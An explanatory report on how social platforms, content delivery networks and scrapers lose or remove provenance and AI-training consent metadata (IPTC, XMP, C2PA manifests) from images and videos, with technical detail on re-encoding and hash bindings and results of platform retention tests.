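# How social platforms, content delivery networks and scrapers remove provenance and consent signals from media files

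## The signals, where they are stored, and who relies on them

Digital images, videos and sound recordings can carry machine-readable information about themselves. A provenance signal records who or what made a work and how it has changed since. A rights signal records who owns the work and on what terms others may use it, including whether they may train AI on it. Rules on AI labelling depend on software recognising a generated image from the information attached to it, and rules that let creators opt out of AI training depend on developers' software finding the objection. But most people receive files through intermediaries such as social platforms and content delivery networks, which often delete this information.

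Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. Her camera writes the time, the exposure settings and perhaps the location into the file. She then uses her laptop to add a caption, her name and a copyright notice, and sets a field to prohibit generative AI training. Her agency posts the picture on its website and its social media accounts, and other people copy it from there.

The second picture, a real one, shows a cute robot drawing at a garden table. Brendan Quinn of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains the main standard for photo metadata, made it with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator in November 2025. IPTC's user guide reproduces the picture's metadata as a model. Separate fields record the AI system, the prompt and the person who wrote the prompt. The creator field is blank because many countries tie it to ownership of the intellectual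 property, and early legal decisions have found that AI output does not give rise to any.

Someone who comes across the robot online needs to know that a model made it, and an AI developer who collects the flood picture needs to know that the photographer has refused consent. Either fact can be stored in one of five places: in ordinary metadata inside the file, in a signed record inside the file, in the pixels, on the website, or in an outside database. Where it is stored largely determines what can destroy it.

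### Metadata inside the file

Embedded metadata is information stored in the same file as the picture. EXIF is the camera's technical record, IPTC is a vocabulary of descriptive fields, and XMP is a format for writing such fields into a file.

The camera writes EXIF (Exchangeable image file format) data when it takes a picture, and photo software reads it to sort pictures by date or place them on a map. Camera makers and their trade associations control these formats. IPTC leaves technical metadata to them for that reason, according to its *About the Standard* (2024).

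News organisations founded the IPTC in 1965, and in 1990 it developed the Information Interchange Model (IIM), a set of fields for exchanging news of any kind. A few years later Adobe built a subset of them into Photoshop, and people used them to add captions and credits to millions of photographs. In 2001 Adobe introduced the Extensible Metadata Platform (XMP), a text-based format with far more room than IIM, which allows 32 bytes for a photographer's name. IPTC and Adobe redefined the old fields for XMP in 2004 under the name IPTC Core. IPTC added a second group, IPTC Extension, in 2008 and has put nearly all new fields there since.

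Rijo (2026), in *Explaining IPTC metadata*, counts 25 properties in IPTC Core and 41 in IPTC Extension, and the Extension properties exist only in XMP. A JPEG file stores IIM and XMP data in separate header segments, so software that keeps the IIM data but discards the XMP data will preserve the photographer's name and delete every Extension field. Those fields include Digital Source Type and Data Mining, the two on which AI labels and training opt-outs most depend.

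Digital Source Type records how an image was made, using one value from a fixed list. The flood photograph would carry digitalCapture, and a wholly generated image should carry trainedAlgorithmicMedia, which IPTC's *Digital Source Type* (2024) describes as "Created using Generative AI". A photograph altered with a generative tool has its own value, compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia. The list does not cover motive, and IPTC deliberately included no term for a deepfake when it proposed the AI terms in 2022. Google, Midjourney and Shutterstock committed in 2023 to writing the generative value into their images. Google, Meta and Pinterest read the field.

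IPTC added the Data Mining property in October 2023. Its values come from the PLUS Coalition, a standards body for picture licensing, and IPTC's announcement lists seven of them:

- unspecified
- allowed
- prohibited
- prohibited for AI or machine-learning training
- prohibited for generative AI or machine-learning training
- prohibited except for search engine indexing
- prohibited subject to a constraint that the owner spells out in another field

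A photographer can set the property in picture-desk software such as Photo Mechanic. The intended reader is whoever assembles a training dataset.

Nothing authenticates any of these fields. IPTC's instructions show a single command in ExifTool, a free utility, that writes the training prohibition into a video file. Anyone with the file can run it, whether or not they own the work. Rijo points out that a similar command with an empty value deletes a field, and that neither change leaves a trace in the file.

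### The signed manifest

The C2PA manifest, which its promoters call a Content Credential when they speak to the public, addresses that weakness. Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 to promote provenance technology, while Microsoft and the BBC led a similar effort, Project Origin. The two efforts merged into the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021, according to NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance the US National Security Agency wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts. The coalition then had just over 200 members. By July 2026 it had more than 400, in addition to a steering committee that includes Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (IPTC, 2026). Some of these companies also run the platforms and networks that carry pictures.

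A camera or program builds a manifest in a fixed order, starting with a set of assertions. Each assertion is a statement about the file, such as its time of capture, a crop, or the use of a generative model. C2PA uses IPTC's Digital Source Type values to record the use of a generative model. The program also computes a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the file's bytes that changes if any of them change, and records it among the assertions. This hash, called the hard binding, ties the manifest to one exact file. The program then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key, producing the claim signature. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the program normally embeds in the file.

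To check the file, software recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one, tests the signature against the signer's public key, and looks for the signer's certificate on a list that C2PA maintains. Altering a pixel or a statement produces a mismatch. The list became necessary because early versions of the specification let people sign with certificates they had issued to themselves, and checking software accepted these as trusted. The NSA notes that C2PA has since closed this gap.

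A valid signature shows that a known signer attached these statements to this file and that nobody has changed either since, but not that the statements are true. The software recognises only information that someone inserted on purpose, as World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* stresses, so it does not look for traces of AI in the picture. Under C2PA's current rules, the signer is usually the tool rather than a person, so the manifest on the flood picture would carry the signature of the camera or the editing program. An agency that wants its own name under the picture adds a separate identity assertion with a second certificate, following a specification from an allied group, the Creator Assertions Working Group.

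If an image's Digital Source Type is stored only in XMP, anyone can change it to digitalCapture and the result looks genuine, whereas the same change in a C2PA manifest breaks the signature, which a reader can check. C2PA also provides a way to copy EXIF, IPTC and XMP fields into a signed assertion, so an image can carry the same information twice. Neither system prevents deletion. IPTC describes C2PA metadata as "removable by design", saying that many tools have legitimate reasons to remove metadata. A file whose manifest has been removed looks the same as one that never had a manifest.

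The hard binding also breaks when a website shrinks a picture for a phone screen, because resizing changes the file's bytes, as tampering would, and the old hash no longer matches. IPTC therefore tells publishers to sign every size of an image that their systems generate.

OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft write manifests into the output of their AI tools. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony sell cameras that sign files at capture, mostly expensive models for professionals, and Google's Pixel phones also support the standard. TikTok and LinkedIn read manifests. On most other sites, viewers can see the manifest only if they have installed a browser extension.

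### Signals in the pixels, on the website and in registries

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the picture or sound itself, so deleting the metadata leaves it in place. It usually carries an identifier, or just indicates that a particular company's model made the work. Google puts its SynthID watermark into images from its Gemini model, and OpenAI has announced that it will also adopt SynthID. The company that runs the watermark, or someone it has given a detector to, reads it. IPTC says this arrangement is closed because others could easily reverse-engineer a published algorithm.

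A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from what a work looks or sounds like. The software stores the code in a database and leaves the file unchanged. A near-identical copy should produce a matching code, so a picture's fingerprint, unlike its cryptographic hash, should stay the same when someone resizes it.

A registry is a database, separate from the media file, where a rightsholder or agency may record a picture's owner and licence terms. IPTC provides a field for the names of the registry and the entry. Companies that sign C2PA manifests can also store copies of them online. Someone who finds a stray copy of the flood picture can consult the registry if they can identify the right entry. If the file has lost its metadata, a watermark or fingerprint can identify the entry. C2PA calls a watermark or fingerprint used this way a soft binding, and it calls a manifest with both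 a hard and a soft binding durable Content Credentials. All such matching is statistical, and IPTC warns of both false matches and missed ones.

The signals described so far are asset-based, meaning that they belong to the work and are meant to follow it. Location-based signals belong to a web address. The best known is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's operator lists the automated programs that may not fetch its pages. The server can also send a reservation of rights in an HTTP header, the block of technical information that accompanies a page. A newer protocol, TDMRep, lets a site reserve its rights over text and data mining. *TDM Reservation Protocol Version 1.0, Semantic vocabulary* (Le Meur, 2024) defines the protocol's terms. Site operators write these signals for crawlers, which may or may not read them before downloading anything.

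A location-based signal such as robots.txt is unaffected when a picture is resized, but it applies to an address and doesn't cover copies elsewhere. When a newspaper licenses the flood picture, the newspaper's robots.txt governs that copy, and the photographer cannot edit it. IPTC and PLUS's *The Data Mining embedded image/video metadata property*, a position paper for an internet standards workshop, uses this limitation to argue for terms embedded in the file. In its summary, IPTC calls robots.txt alone "not a viable solution". The argument is sound, but it assumes that the terms stay in the file. In its user guide, IPTC itself warns site administrators that their own publishing systems may be stripping the fields out.

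### The intermediaries and the two public uses

Three kinds of intermediary handle the two pictures before people see or use them. A social platform accepts an upload, makes its own versions of the file and shows those in its feeds. A content delivery network (CDN) is a set of servers that keeps copies of a website's files close to its visitors. Many CDNs also shrink or convert images, and the website's content management system often does too. A scraper is a program that downloads pages and files in bulk for a search index or an AI training set. Any of these intermediaries can read a signal, pass it on or lose it, and some read a signal without passing it on.

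The first public use of these signals is labelling AI content. A platform that finds trainedAlgorithmicMedia or an equivalent assertion in an upload can label the picture as made or altered by AI, without guessing from the pixels. TikTok does this with C2PA manifests. Pinterest does it with the IPTC field, according to *Pinterest uses IPTC metadata to signal AI-generated images* by CEPIC, the trade body for picture agencies. IPTC presents automatic labelling to platforms partly as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's code of practice recommends that AI companies apply both metadata and a watermark.

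The second use is opting out of AI training. A rightsholder declares in machine-readable form that others may not mine the work, and a developer who respects the declaration leaves the work out of the dataset. The declaration can be the Data Mining property, a C2PA assertion on training, a line in robots.txt or a TDMRep file. The European Commission has been assessing which of these competing protocols to recognise, and in July 2026 IPTC expected a final list late that year. AI developers can also use provenance signals to identify generated media before they train on it, which the NSA advises organisations to do because models trained on the output of earlier models degrade.

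### What a missing signal means

If the robot image appears on a stranger's page with no metadata, the generator may never have written any, someone may have removed it on purpose, or an intermediary may have dropped it routinely. People who remove metadata on purpose may do so to deceive or for a legitimate reason. IPTC advises newsrooms to delete all earlier C2PA data before publishing and then sign the file again, because the old data may expose a source's location. Intermediaries can drop metadata even when they show that a file was signed. LinkedIn, for example, displays a Content Credentials pin on a signed picture, but the copy it displays no longer contains the manifest, so a reader who saves that copy and runs it through a checking tool finds no credentials.

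C2PA, NSA and IPTC disagree on what people should infer from missing credentials. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without them, and adds that it does not want a two-tier system in which such media are universally less trusted. NSA holds that missing provenance should not by itself count against a work, though it expects public suspicion to grow as credentials become common. IPTC hopes for roughly that outcome, with the absence of C2PA metadata becoming a sufficient sign that content might not be trustworthy.

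IPTC's hope depends on files keeping their original credentials. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 images are AI-generated and half of those 200 carry an accurate tag. If every tag survives, 100 of the 900 untagged images are AI-generated, or 11%, so a missing tag is modest evidence that an image is not AI-generated. If intermediaries strip nine in ten tags, 190 of the 990 untagged images are AI-generated, or 19%. That is close to the 20% rate among all the images, so a missing tag is almost worthless as evidence.

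When an opt-out is missing, the ambiguity mainly disadvantages the owner. Under IPTC's specification, the absence of a prohibition does not mean the owner grants permission. But an opt-out rule requires the owner to object, and a developer who finds the flood picture without its Data Mining field cannot tell whether the photographer objected or never considered the question.

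## What happens to a file when it is resized and re-encoded

When the photographer's agency posts the flood picture on social media, the platform makes several smaller files from the upload and sends those to the agency's followers instead of the original. Each is a new file, so it contains the caption, the copyright notice and the training prohibition only if the platform's software copies them.

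### One upload, several new files

Suppose the agency uploads a JPEG 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. The platform's server checks that the file is a permitted type of image, then decodes it, which undoes the compression and recovers the colour of every pixel. The server's memory now holds a grid of 12 million pixels. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the grid has no place for a caption or a training prohibition.

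The server then rotates the picture if necessary. A camera held on its side usually saves the pixels as the sensor recorded them and adds an orientation value to the EXIF data that viewing software uses to turn the picture upright. Once the server has rotated the pixels themselves, it no longer needs that value.

The server then resizes the image. For a version 1,080 pixels wide, it computes a grid of 1,080 by 810 pixels, in which each new pixel blends about 14 old ones. It compresses this grid into a new JPEG and stores the file. It does the same for every other size it needs, such as a thumbnail and a full-screen version. In its technical specification (version 2.2, 2025), C2PA calls such a version an asset rendition, meaning a copy re-encoded or scaled without an editorial change.

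A JPEG file is a sequence of segments, each beginning with a short marker that gives its type. The segments of the flood picture might come in this order:

| Segment | Contents |
|---|---|
| SOI | Start of the file |
| APP0 | Basic format information |
| APP1 | EXIF data: time, exposure, orientation, GPS position |
| APP1 (another) | XMP data: creator, Digital Source Type, Data Mining |
| APP2 | Colour profile |
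| APP11 | C2PA manifest |
| APP13 | Older IPTC fields (IIM): caption, byline |
| DQT, SOF0, DHT | Picture dimensions and decompression tables |
| SOS | The compressed picture |
| EOI | End of the file |

A decoder needs only the dimensions, the tables and the compressed image data to recover the pixels, and it can skip the rest of the file. The encoder then writes the smaller JPEG with its own tables and compressed data. It adds an EXIF or XMP segment only if the platform's software supplies one.

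Copying the old EXIF segment unchanged can also cause errors. If the server has already rotated the pixels upright but leaves the old orientation value in the file, viewing software will rotate the picture again. A developer who wants to keep the EXIF data therefore has to correct parts of it, while leaving it out takes no work.

*Getting to the source*, a blog post by Magnet Forensics, which sells software for examining digital evidence, argues that "stripping" is the wrong word for how metadata is lost in re-encoding. In its example, YouTube re-encodes an uploaded video in one format (HEVC), discards the original, and then makes a smaller version in another format (AVC) for public streaming. Someone who downloads the video with a third-party tool gets this smaller version, which is two encodings away from the upload. On this account, the metadata is missing from the public file because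 nobody ever wrote it there, not because somebody deleted it.

The post is right about the mechanism, but it goes too far in concluding that platforms do not delete specific values. It offers no test data, and it describes some of YouTube's encoders as reproducing values from the original, while GPS coordinates and software versions may be missing from the new file. Somebody wrote the code that determines which values carry over, so the omissions may be deliberate. World Privacy Forum also describes a large content delivery network that always discards existing Content Credentials when a customer has switched off the setting for attaching them. Metadata lost in re-encoding is usually more accurately described as "not carried over" than as "deleted", but the loss may still have been avoidable or intended.

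### Why a copied manifest fails

A caption remains usable when software copies it to another file, but a copied C2PA manifest fails validation because its hard binding was computed from the old file's bytes.

The binding's hash cannot cover the manifest, because the hash is stored there and writing it would change the bytes being hashed. The signing program therefore reserves space in the file for the manifest, hashes the rest of the file, and then fills in the space. It records the position and length of that space as an exclusion range, so that a checker can skip the same bytes. In C2PA's sample, the checker skips 4,213 bytes starting at byte 9,960 and hashes the rest.

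A toy file of ten numbers shows the effect of resizing. The first number, 12, is the file's header, and the second, 8, is the GPS position. The next three numbers are the manifest, and the last five, 40, 41, 43, 90 and 5, are the picture. The toy hash is the last two digits of the sum of all the numbers outside the manifest. The signer records this hash and an exclusion range covering the manifest's three places. A platform then shrinks the picture to three numbers and copies the header, the GPS position and the manifest exactly.

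| File | Numbers outside the manifest | Sum | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 8, 40, 41, 43, 90, 5 | 239 | 39 |
| Resized copy | 12, 8, 50, 70, 6 | 146 | 46 |

The copied manifest still contains 39, but the checker now computes 46 and rejects the manifest. The signature on the statements remains intact, so the checker can still confirm who signed them, but not that they belong to this picture. Real manifests use hashes of at least 256 bits, so the platform has no practical way to adjust the smaller picture until its hash matches the old one.

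Changing only the metadata can break the binding too. If a program deletes a 6,000-byte EXIF segment from C2PA's sample file, the manifest moves from byte 9,960 to byte 3,960 and the checker skips the wrong bytes. For JPEGs, C2PA recommends a different method, which lists the segments by name and hashes them in groups. This method doesn't depend on byte positions, but its hashes still cover the compressed picture, and the check fails if someone adds a segment that is not on the list.

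A platform that copies manifests without repairing them would therefore make authentic pictures appear altered. If the platform cannot repair a manifest, omitting it does less harm to the photographer's reputation, but also removes her evidence.

### What the hash leaves out

C2PA lets signers exclude ordinary metadata, as well as the manifest, from the hash. Suppose the signer of the toy file also excludes the GPS position. The remaining numbers add up to 231 and the hash is 31. If someone then changes the position from 8 to 3, the hash is still 31 and the file passes the check.

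In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) inserted a false GPS position into a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, a phone that signs its pictures but places the GPS data in an exclusion range, which the signature does not cover. Proofmode Verify, a checking tool that C2PA's certification programme lists as conforming, did not detect the change and displayed the false position.

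The team, which included a researcher from the NSA, calls the protection that C2PA promises "weak file integrity", meaning that a checker detects changes only to bytes outside the exclusion range. They argue that a trustworthy system needs strong file integrity, where a checker detects a change to any bit of the file, including the ordinary metadata.

C2PA's rules address part of this problem. They do not treat excluded metadata as a statement by the signer, and they advise signers to copy any values they can vouch for into a signed assertion. Checking tools must also record an informational code when they find extra exclusions. These precautions help a viewer only if the tool displays signed and unsigned values differently. In the Pixel test, a user would have seen the false position beside a valid signature.

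Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA does not deliver even the weaker guarantee. Its rules do not require checking tools to find out whether the issuer has revoked a signing certificate, for example because someone stole the key. A thief can then change the pixels, compute a new hash and sign the result. Someone used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation.

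The researchers were also able to replace the trusted timestamp on a signed image without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of its specification in January 2026. The researchers report that version 2.4, published that April, addresses none of their concerns.

These findings matter to any intermediary that builds new manifests from old files. A platform that copies the GPS position from the Pixel photograph into its own signed assertion vouches for a value that nobody had protected. The copied position belongs in the separate list that C2PA provides for information a signer has gathered from elsewhere and does not vouch for.

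### Signing the new version

An intermediary can repair the binding by signing each new file itself. The platform first checks the manifest in the upload, while it still has the original bytes. After resizing the flood picture, it starts a new manifest with a c2pa.opened action, which records that it worked from an existing file. It adds c2pa.resized for the new dimensions, or c2pa.transcoded if it changed the encoding.

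The new manifest identifies the upload as an ingredient, C2PA's term for an earlier file used to make the current one. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer documentation lists three relationships an ingredient can have to the new file. A resized copy calls for parentOf, while componentOf and inputTo cover cases such as a photograph pasted into a poster. The platform copies the old manifest into the new file beside its own, computes a hash of the new file and signs the new manifest with its own key. Checkers then compare the picture with the newest manifest, which is now the active one.

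C2PA also has a lighter type of manifest, the update manifest, for adding information without changing the content. A platform cannot use it for a resized picture, because an update manifest may not contain a new hard binding or record a resize. The platform cannot embed one manifest that matches every size either, because a manifest may contain only one hard binding. If it writes six versions of the flood picture, it has to create six manifests.

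A reader who checks one of these copies can confirm that the platform signed the smaller picture, and can test the camera's or editing program's signature on the old manifest. But C2PA acknowledges that the reader cannot validate an ingredient's hard binding, because its original bytes are no longer there. The reader has to trust the platform's record that it resized the picture described in the old manifest and did not substitute another one. The manifest can also contain a thumbnail of the original, which allows a rough comparison by eye.

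Whether a re-signed picture looks trustworthy depends partly on who signed it. The guidance that World Privacy Forum examined recommends showing an "untrusted edit" in the picture's history when an unrecognised signer has handled it. A small website that re-signs its pictures without a recognised certificate could therefore make a genuine photograph look suspicious.

Some intermediaries may be tempted to sign a new manifest and ignore what the old file contained. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a file can then carry a valid manifest asserting human authorship while a watermark in its pixels indicates AI generation. The two checks are independent, so software that tests only the manifest accepts the file. Carrying the earlier manifest forward at least preserves any statement about AI that it contained.

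*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Microsoft researchers, suggests that platforms let users download the complete manifest details or explore them in another tool. This does not depend on embedding everything in every copy. It would preserve the history of edits for anyone who looks for it on the platform, but would not help someone who finds a saved copy of the flood picture elsewhere. The report also rates signed metadata as resistant to forgery but not to removal by platforms.

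### Other formats, video and screenshots

Converting the flood picture from JPEG to another image format raises the same difficulties and adds a new one, because each format stores metadata in its own way. A JPEG holds its manifest in APP11 segments, while a PNG uses a caBX chunk, so the converter has to move each kind of metadata to the right place. Some formats, such as BMP, cannot hold a manifest, so the signer must store it separately. If a file has XMP data, C2PA suggests putting a link to the separately stored manifest there, but a converter that drops the XMP data also drops the link.

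For long videos, C2PA allows the signer to divide the content into blocks and hash each one. The manifest stores the hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree, which lets a player check one block without downloading the whole video. This suits streaming, but transcoding changes the compressed content of the blocks, so the hashes no longer match. Moving the same compressed video into a different container can also cause a mismatch, because C2PA's method for MP4-type files includes the positions of the file's main parts in the hash. In Magnet Forensics' YouTube example, the platform would have to sign the video after each of its two encodings to keep an unbroken record.

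A screenshot copies none of the original file's metadata or its manifest, because the phone or computer never opens that file. It saves the pixels on its display as a new image, often with the buttons and captions around the picture. The device could sign the screenshot as a new image, but it could not record the photograph as its parent. Only a signal in the picture itself, such as a watermark, might survive.

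### Why intermediaries leave metadata out

File size is a reasonable objection to large manifests on small pictures. In one common procedure, C2PA recommends reserving 25 kilobytes for the signature alone, and the reserved space stays in the finished file. That would more than double the download size of a 20-kilobyte thumbnail. The file also keeps its earlier manifests when a new one is added, so it grows each time an intermediary re-signs it.

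C2PA's implementation guidance suggests compressing the manifest when it is large and the picture is small, and the specification allows a signer to store the manifest outside the file. By contrast, a photographer's name, a licence link and a training prohibition take up about a kilobyte of text, so size is a weak reason for discarding them.

Re-signing also takes time, because it is much more work than copying a few text fields. For each new version, the platform has to compute a hash and sign with a protected key. C2PA also encourages it to obtain a timestamp from an outside authority, because a manifest without one stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires. A large platform would have to repeat all this for every size of every upload.

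Platforms have a security reason to read as little of an uploaded file as possible. Uploaded metadata is untrusted, and its nested lengths and offsets can trigger bugs in the software that reads it. GitLab's software, which stores and manages code, used ExifTool to remove unwanted metadata from uploaded images. In 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in ExifTool to run commands on servers belonging to GitLab users. Selective removal carries this risk because a program must parse the metadata before it can decide what to delete, so the case supports writing a clean new file instead.

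C2PA leaves the space reserved for the manifest out of the hash, so an attacker might replace the padding there with data that changes how a program interprets the file. As a related precaution, a checker must confirm that this space contains only the manifest and harmless padding.

Privacy is the strongest reason for removing metadata. The GPS coordinates in a photograph taken at home can reveal the photographer's address. The coordinates in the flood picture might show where a confidential source lives, and a name in the creator field could endanger someone who has documented police abuse. People often upload pictures without knowing that they contain this information.

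The World Privacy Forum finds that signed provenance can increase these risks, because C2PA tools may automatically record precise locations and details about creators. C2PA acknowledges in its own assessment of possible harms that people could lose control over personal information and that governments could misuse the system. It asks developers to let creators choose what to include and to get their clear consent before collecting data, but it cannot enforce this.

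A platform could reduce these dangers without deleting all of a file's metadata. It could remove the GPS position and the camera's serial number but keep the Digital Source Type and Data Mining fields, since an AI label and a training opt-out can both work without a location or the creator's name. Names are harder to handle automatically, because the same field may hold a credit that a press photographer relies on for income or a name that could endanger an anonymous witness. A platform would have to ask the uploader whether to keep the name.

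For signed manifests, C2PA offers redaction, which removes an assertion from an earlier manifest without invalidating the original signature. This works because the signature covers a list of the assertions' hashes, not the assertions themselves. If one assertion in the flood picture contains both the GPS position and the camera model, the agency can delete it or overwrite it with zeros, and list it as redacted in a new manifest. The agency can also give a standard reason, such as the presence of personal information, and add a new assertion with only the camera model. The checker confirms that the old content is gone.

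However, the new manifest still shows that someone removed an assertion, and the assertion's label may reveal what kind of information it contained. C2PA does not allow redaction of the record of actions such as crops and colour changes, which it considers essential to the picture's history. Its harms assessment also warns that redacted information may still be accessible in some cases.

The EXIF data can hold a second copy of the GPS position, which redacting the manifest does not remove. The agency has to delete that copy separately, which breaks the hard binding if the hash covers the EXIF segment. Excluding the segment from the hash avoids this, but allows the kind of forgery that succeeded with the Pixel photograph. Golaszewski and colleagues propose handling such redactions with additional signatures, so that the whole file remains protected. Until tools support something like this,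 a newsroom protecting a source has good reason to follow IPTC's advice to delete the earlier C2PA data and sign the picture again, even though readers then lose the camera's signature.

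## How much metadata survives on social platforms

Few platforms publish what they do with the metadata in uploaded files. Outsiders can find out by uploading a file with known metadata, downloading it and comparing the two copies. IPTC tested photographs this way in 2013, 2016 and 2019. Tests since 2025 mostly use AI-generated files and look for C2PA manifests and other marks of AI.

### The IPTC tests, 2013 to 2019

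IPTC began testing because professional photographers had complained that pictures they shared on social media lost their metadata, as IPTC's managing director, Michael Steidl, explained in *Social Media Photo Metadata Test 2016* (2016).

IPTC's *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* (2019) describes the test procedure. A tester uploaded a photograph with known values in many metadata fields, such as IPTC's reference image, which has a test value in every field of the standard. The tester noted which values the site displayed, then tried to retrieve the picture with the browser's "Save As" command and with the site's own download button. "Save As" captures the copy shown on the page, which is often resized. The download button may deliver a different file, sometimes the original upload. The tester read the EXIF, IIM and XMP data in each copy and rated the results green, yellow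 or red.

In 2013, eight sites, including Dropbox, Google+, Pinterest and Tumblr, kept the metadata in every copy a user could save, according to Apogee Photo Magazine's *PHOTO SHARE BEWARE*, which quotes Steidl. Photobucket kept it in one kind of copy but not all. Facebook, Flickr, Twitter and two smaller sites did not preserve it in any copy. IPTC reported that the metadata lost on the three large sites included copyright notes, creators' names and descriptions.

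The 2016 test covered 15 sites, some for the first time. Only Behance, where designers show their portfolios, scored well for both keeping and displaying metadata, and ten sites removed at least some metadata from downloaded pictures (IPTC, 2016). In some cases, a picture lost its metadata only if the site had rescaled it. This is consistent with the loss happening during re-encoding, and Steidl suspected that some companies had not noticed it. People at social media companies later admitted to IPTC that their engineers knew little about metadata and focused on "perfect pixels". IPTC also heard that many professional photographers had given up and were sharing only watermarked pictures or ones of little business value.

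By 2019, whether metadata survived on several sites depended on how the tester retrieved the picture. A copy saved from Flickr had no XMP data, and one saved from Google Photos had no IIM data, but both services also let users download the original file. Dropbox, Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive also delivered the original, but preview images saved from Dropbox or OneDrive had no metadata. The free stock photo sites Pexels, Pixabay and Unsplash stripped the metadata from the files testers retrieved. Instagram did not let users save or download pictures, so IPTC could not check what its files contained.

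IPTC found that a copy of the reference image saved from Facebook kept six of the older IIM fields: creator, creator's job title, copyright notice, credit line, source and description writer. It also kept the creator and copyright notice in EXIF, a small improvement on 2016, when Facebook removed all EXIF fields. Everything in XMP was gone. The flood picture would have kept its photographer's name but lost its caption and Digital Source Type. It would also have lost any training prohibition, because the Data Mining field, added later, is stored in XMP too.

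Two other IIM fields had new values after upload, which IPTC assumes Facebook inserted. The Instructions field began with the letters FBMD, and its value stayed the same when a second user saved the picture and uploaded it again. The Job ID field changed with each upload. Press reports at the time accused Facebook of tracking pictures this way, but IPTC found no documentation of either value and drew no conclusion about their purpose. Facebook's software could evidently keep some fields and write others, so re-encoding alone does not explain the loss of the rest.

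### One Sora video on eight platforms

In October 2025, reporters at The Washington Post generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app. They confirmed that the file's Content Credentials named OpenAI as the issuer and described the clip as made with generative AI. They then posted it to eight large social platforms using the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credentials on the video or let users see them some other way, according to the newspaper's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

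One clip is weak evidence about any single platform, which might treat another file differently, but it is better evidence about the eight as a group. If each platform independently kept the credentials on half of all uploads, the chance that all eight would remove them from this clip would be 1 in 256.

Meta and Pinterest had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI images, but had made no such commitment for video. TikTok and LinkedIn had committed to using them for AI video. TikTok (2024) had also said that it would start attaching its own credentials "over the coming months", and that these would remain on downloaded content. A Google spokesperson told the Post that adoption would take time.

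A video can also lose its manifest before anyone posts it. For The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter saved a Sora video in two ways in January 2026. Sora's download button kept the credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without any. A platform can't preserve credentials that were missing at upload, so a retention test is only meaningful if the tester inspects the file first, as the Post did.

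### Seventeen AI files on four platforms

For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran a broader test on 21 September 2026. They used ten AI tools to make nine images and eight videos of a person walking down a street. Before uploading the files, they checked each one with a metadata viewer, the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify page, OpenAI's image checker and Google's Gemini, which can detect the SynthID watermark.

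Fifteen of the 17 files carried at least one machine-readable AI signal. Eleven had a C2PA manifest that the Verify page could read. Meta's image had the IPTC value trainedAlgorithmicMedia, and three files from the Chinese tools Kling and HappyHorse had a simpler AI tag in their metadata. The other two files, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

The researchers posted the files publicly on Instagram, TikTok and X from an empty account with standard settings, and also posted the videos on YouTube. After 24 hours they downloaded what they could and ran the same four checks. Most of the original signals appeared to be gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's tools could detect, such as the SynthID watermark.

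TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote information about its own AI labels into the files, both as ordinary metadata and as C2PA data. Some files downloaded from YouTube also contained C2PA data. In October 2025, the Post had found no credentials on its clip from any platform. In the meantime, TikTok had joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, as C2PA (2026) announced.

The data TikTok adds helps someone who finds a downloaded video elsewhere, but it replaces the original record. It records TikTok's conclusion that the video contains AI-generated media, and TikTok adds it only to files it recognises as AI-generated. TikTok labelled ten of the 17 uploads and missed both OpenAI videos, so downloaded copies of those two probably had neither OpenAI's manifest nor one from TikTok.

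### Messaging apps and original files

WhatsApp compresses a picture sent from the phone's gallery and removes most or all of its metadata, but the same picture attached as a document keeps its EXIF data, according to Citizen Evidence Lab's *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020). The guide recommends attaching photos as documents to human rights investigators, who need to know where and when a witness took a photograph. It also advises them to get the sender's agreement first, because the metadata can expose the photographer.

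A test of XChat, the encrypted messaging feature on X, shows why many people want metadata stripped by default. Reporters for Straight Arrow News' *Not so secret* sent photographs between users of a beta version in 2025 and found that the EXIF data survived. For one picture, the data revealed the phone model (a Google Pixel 8 Pro), the time and the location, a car park at Kansas City's airport. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the reporters that social media sites and chat apps had developed "a good norm" of stripping metadata, and that users had come to expect it. Signal, a rival encrypted app, removes EXIF data from images by default.

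XChat did well by IPTC's standard, since the photograph arrived with its metadata. But IPTC was concerned with professional photographers who had filled in their names on purpose, while the people in Hoffman-Andrews's example did not know that their phones had recorded a location. WhatsApp's arrangement suits both groups better than a single rule would, if senders know about the document option. A press photographer can keep the caption, credit and training prohibition by sending the flood picture to her agency as a document or through a cloud drive, but a public feed usually doesn't give her that choice.

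### Comparing the tests

| Date | Test | Media | Upload and retrieval | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | IPTC | Photographs | 15 sites, copies saved from each | Metadata in every saved copy on eight sites, in none on five |
| 2016 | IPTC | Photographs | 15 sites, copies saved or downloaded | One site scored well; ten removed at least some metadata |
| Spring 2019 | IPTC | Reference photograph | Facebook, "Save As" | A few rights fields in IIM and EXIF, nothing in XMP |
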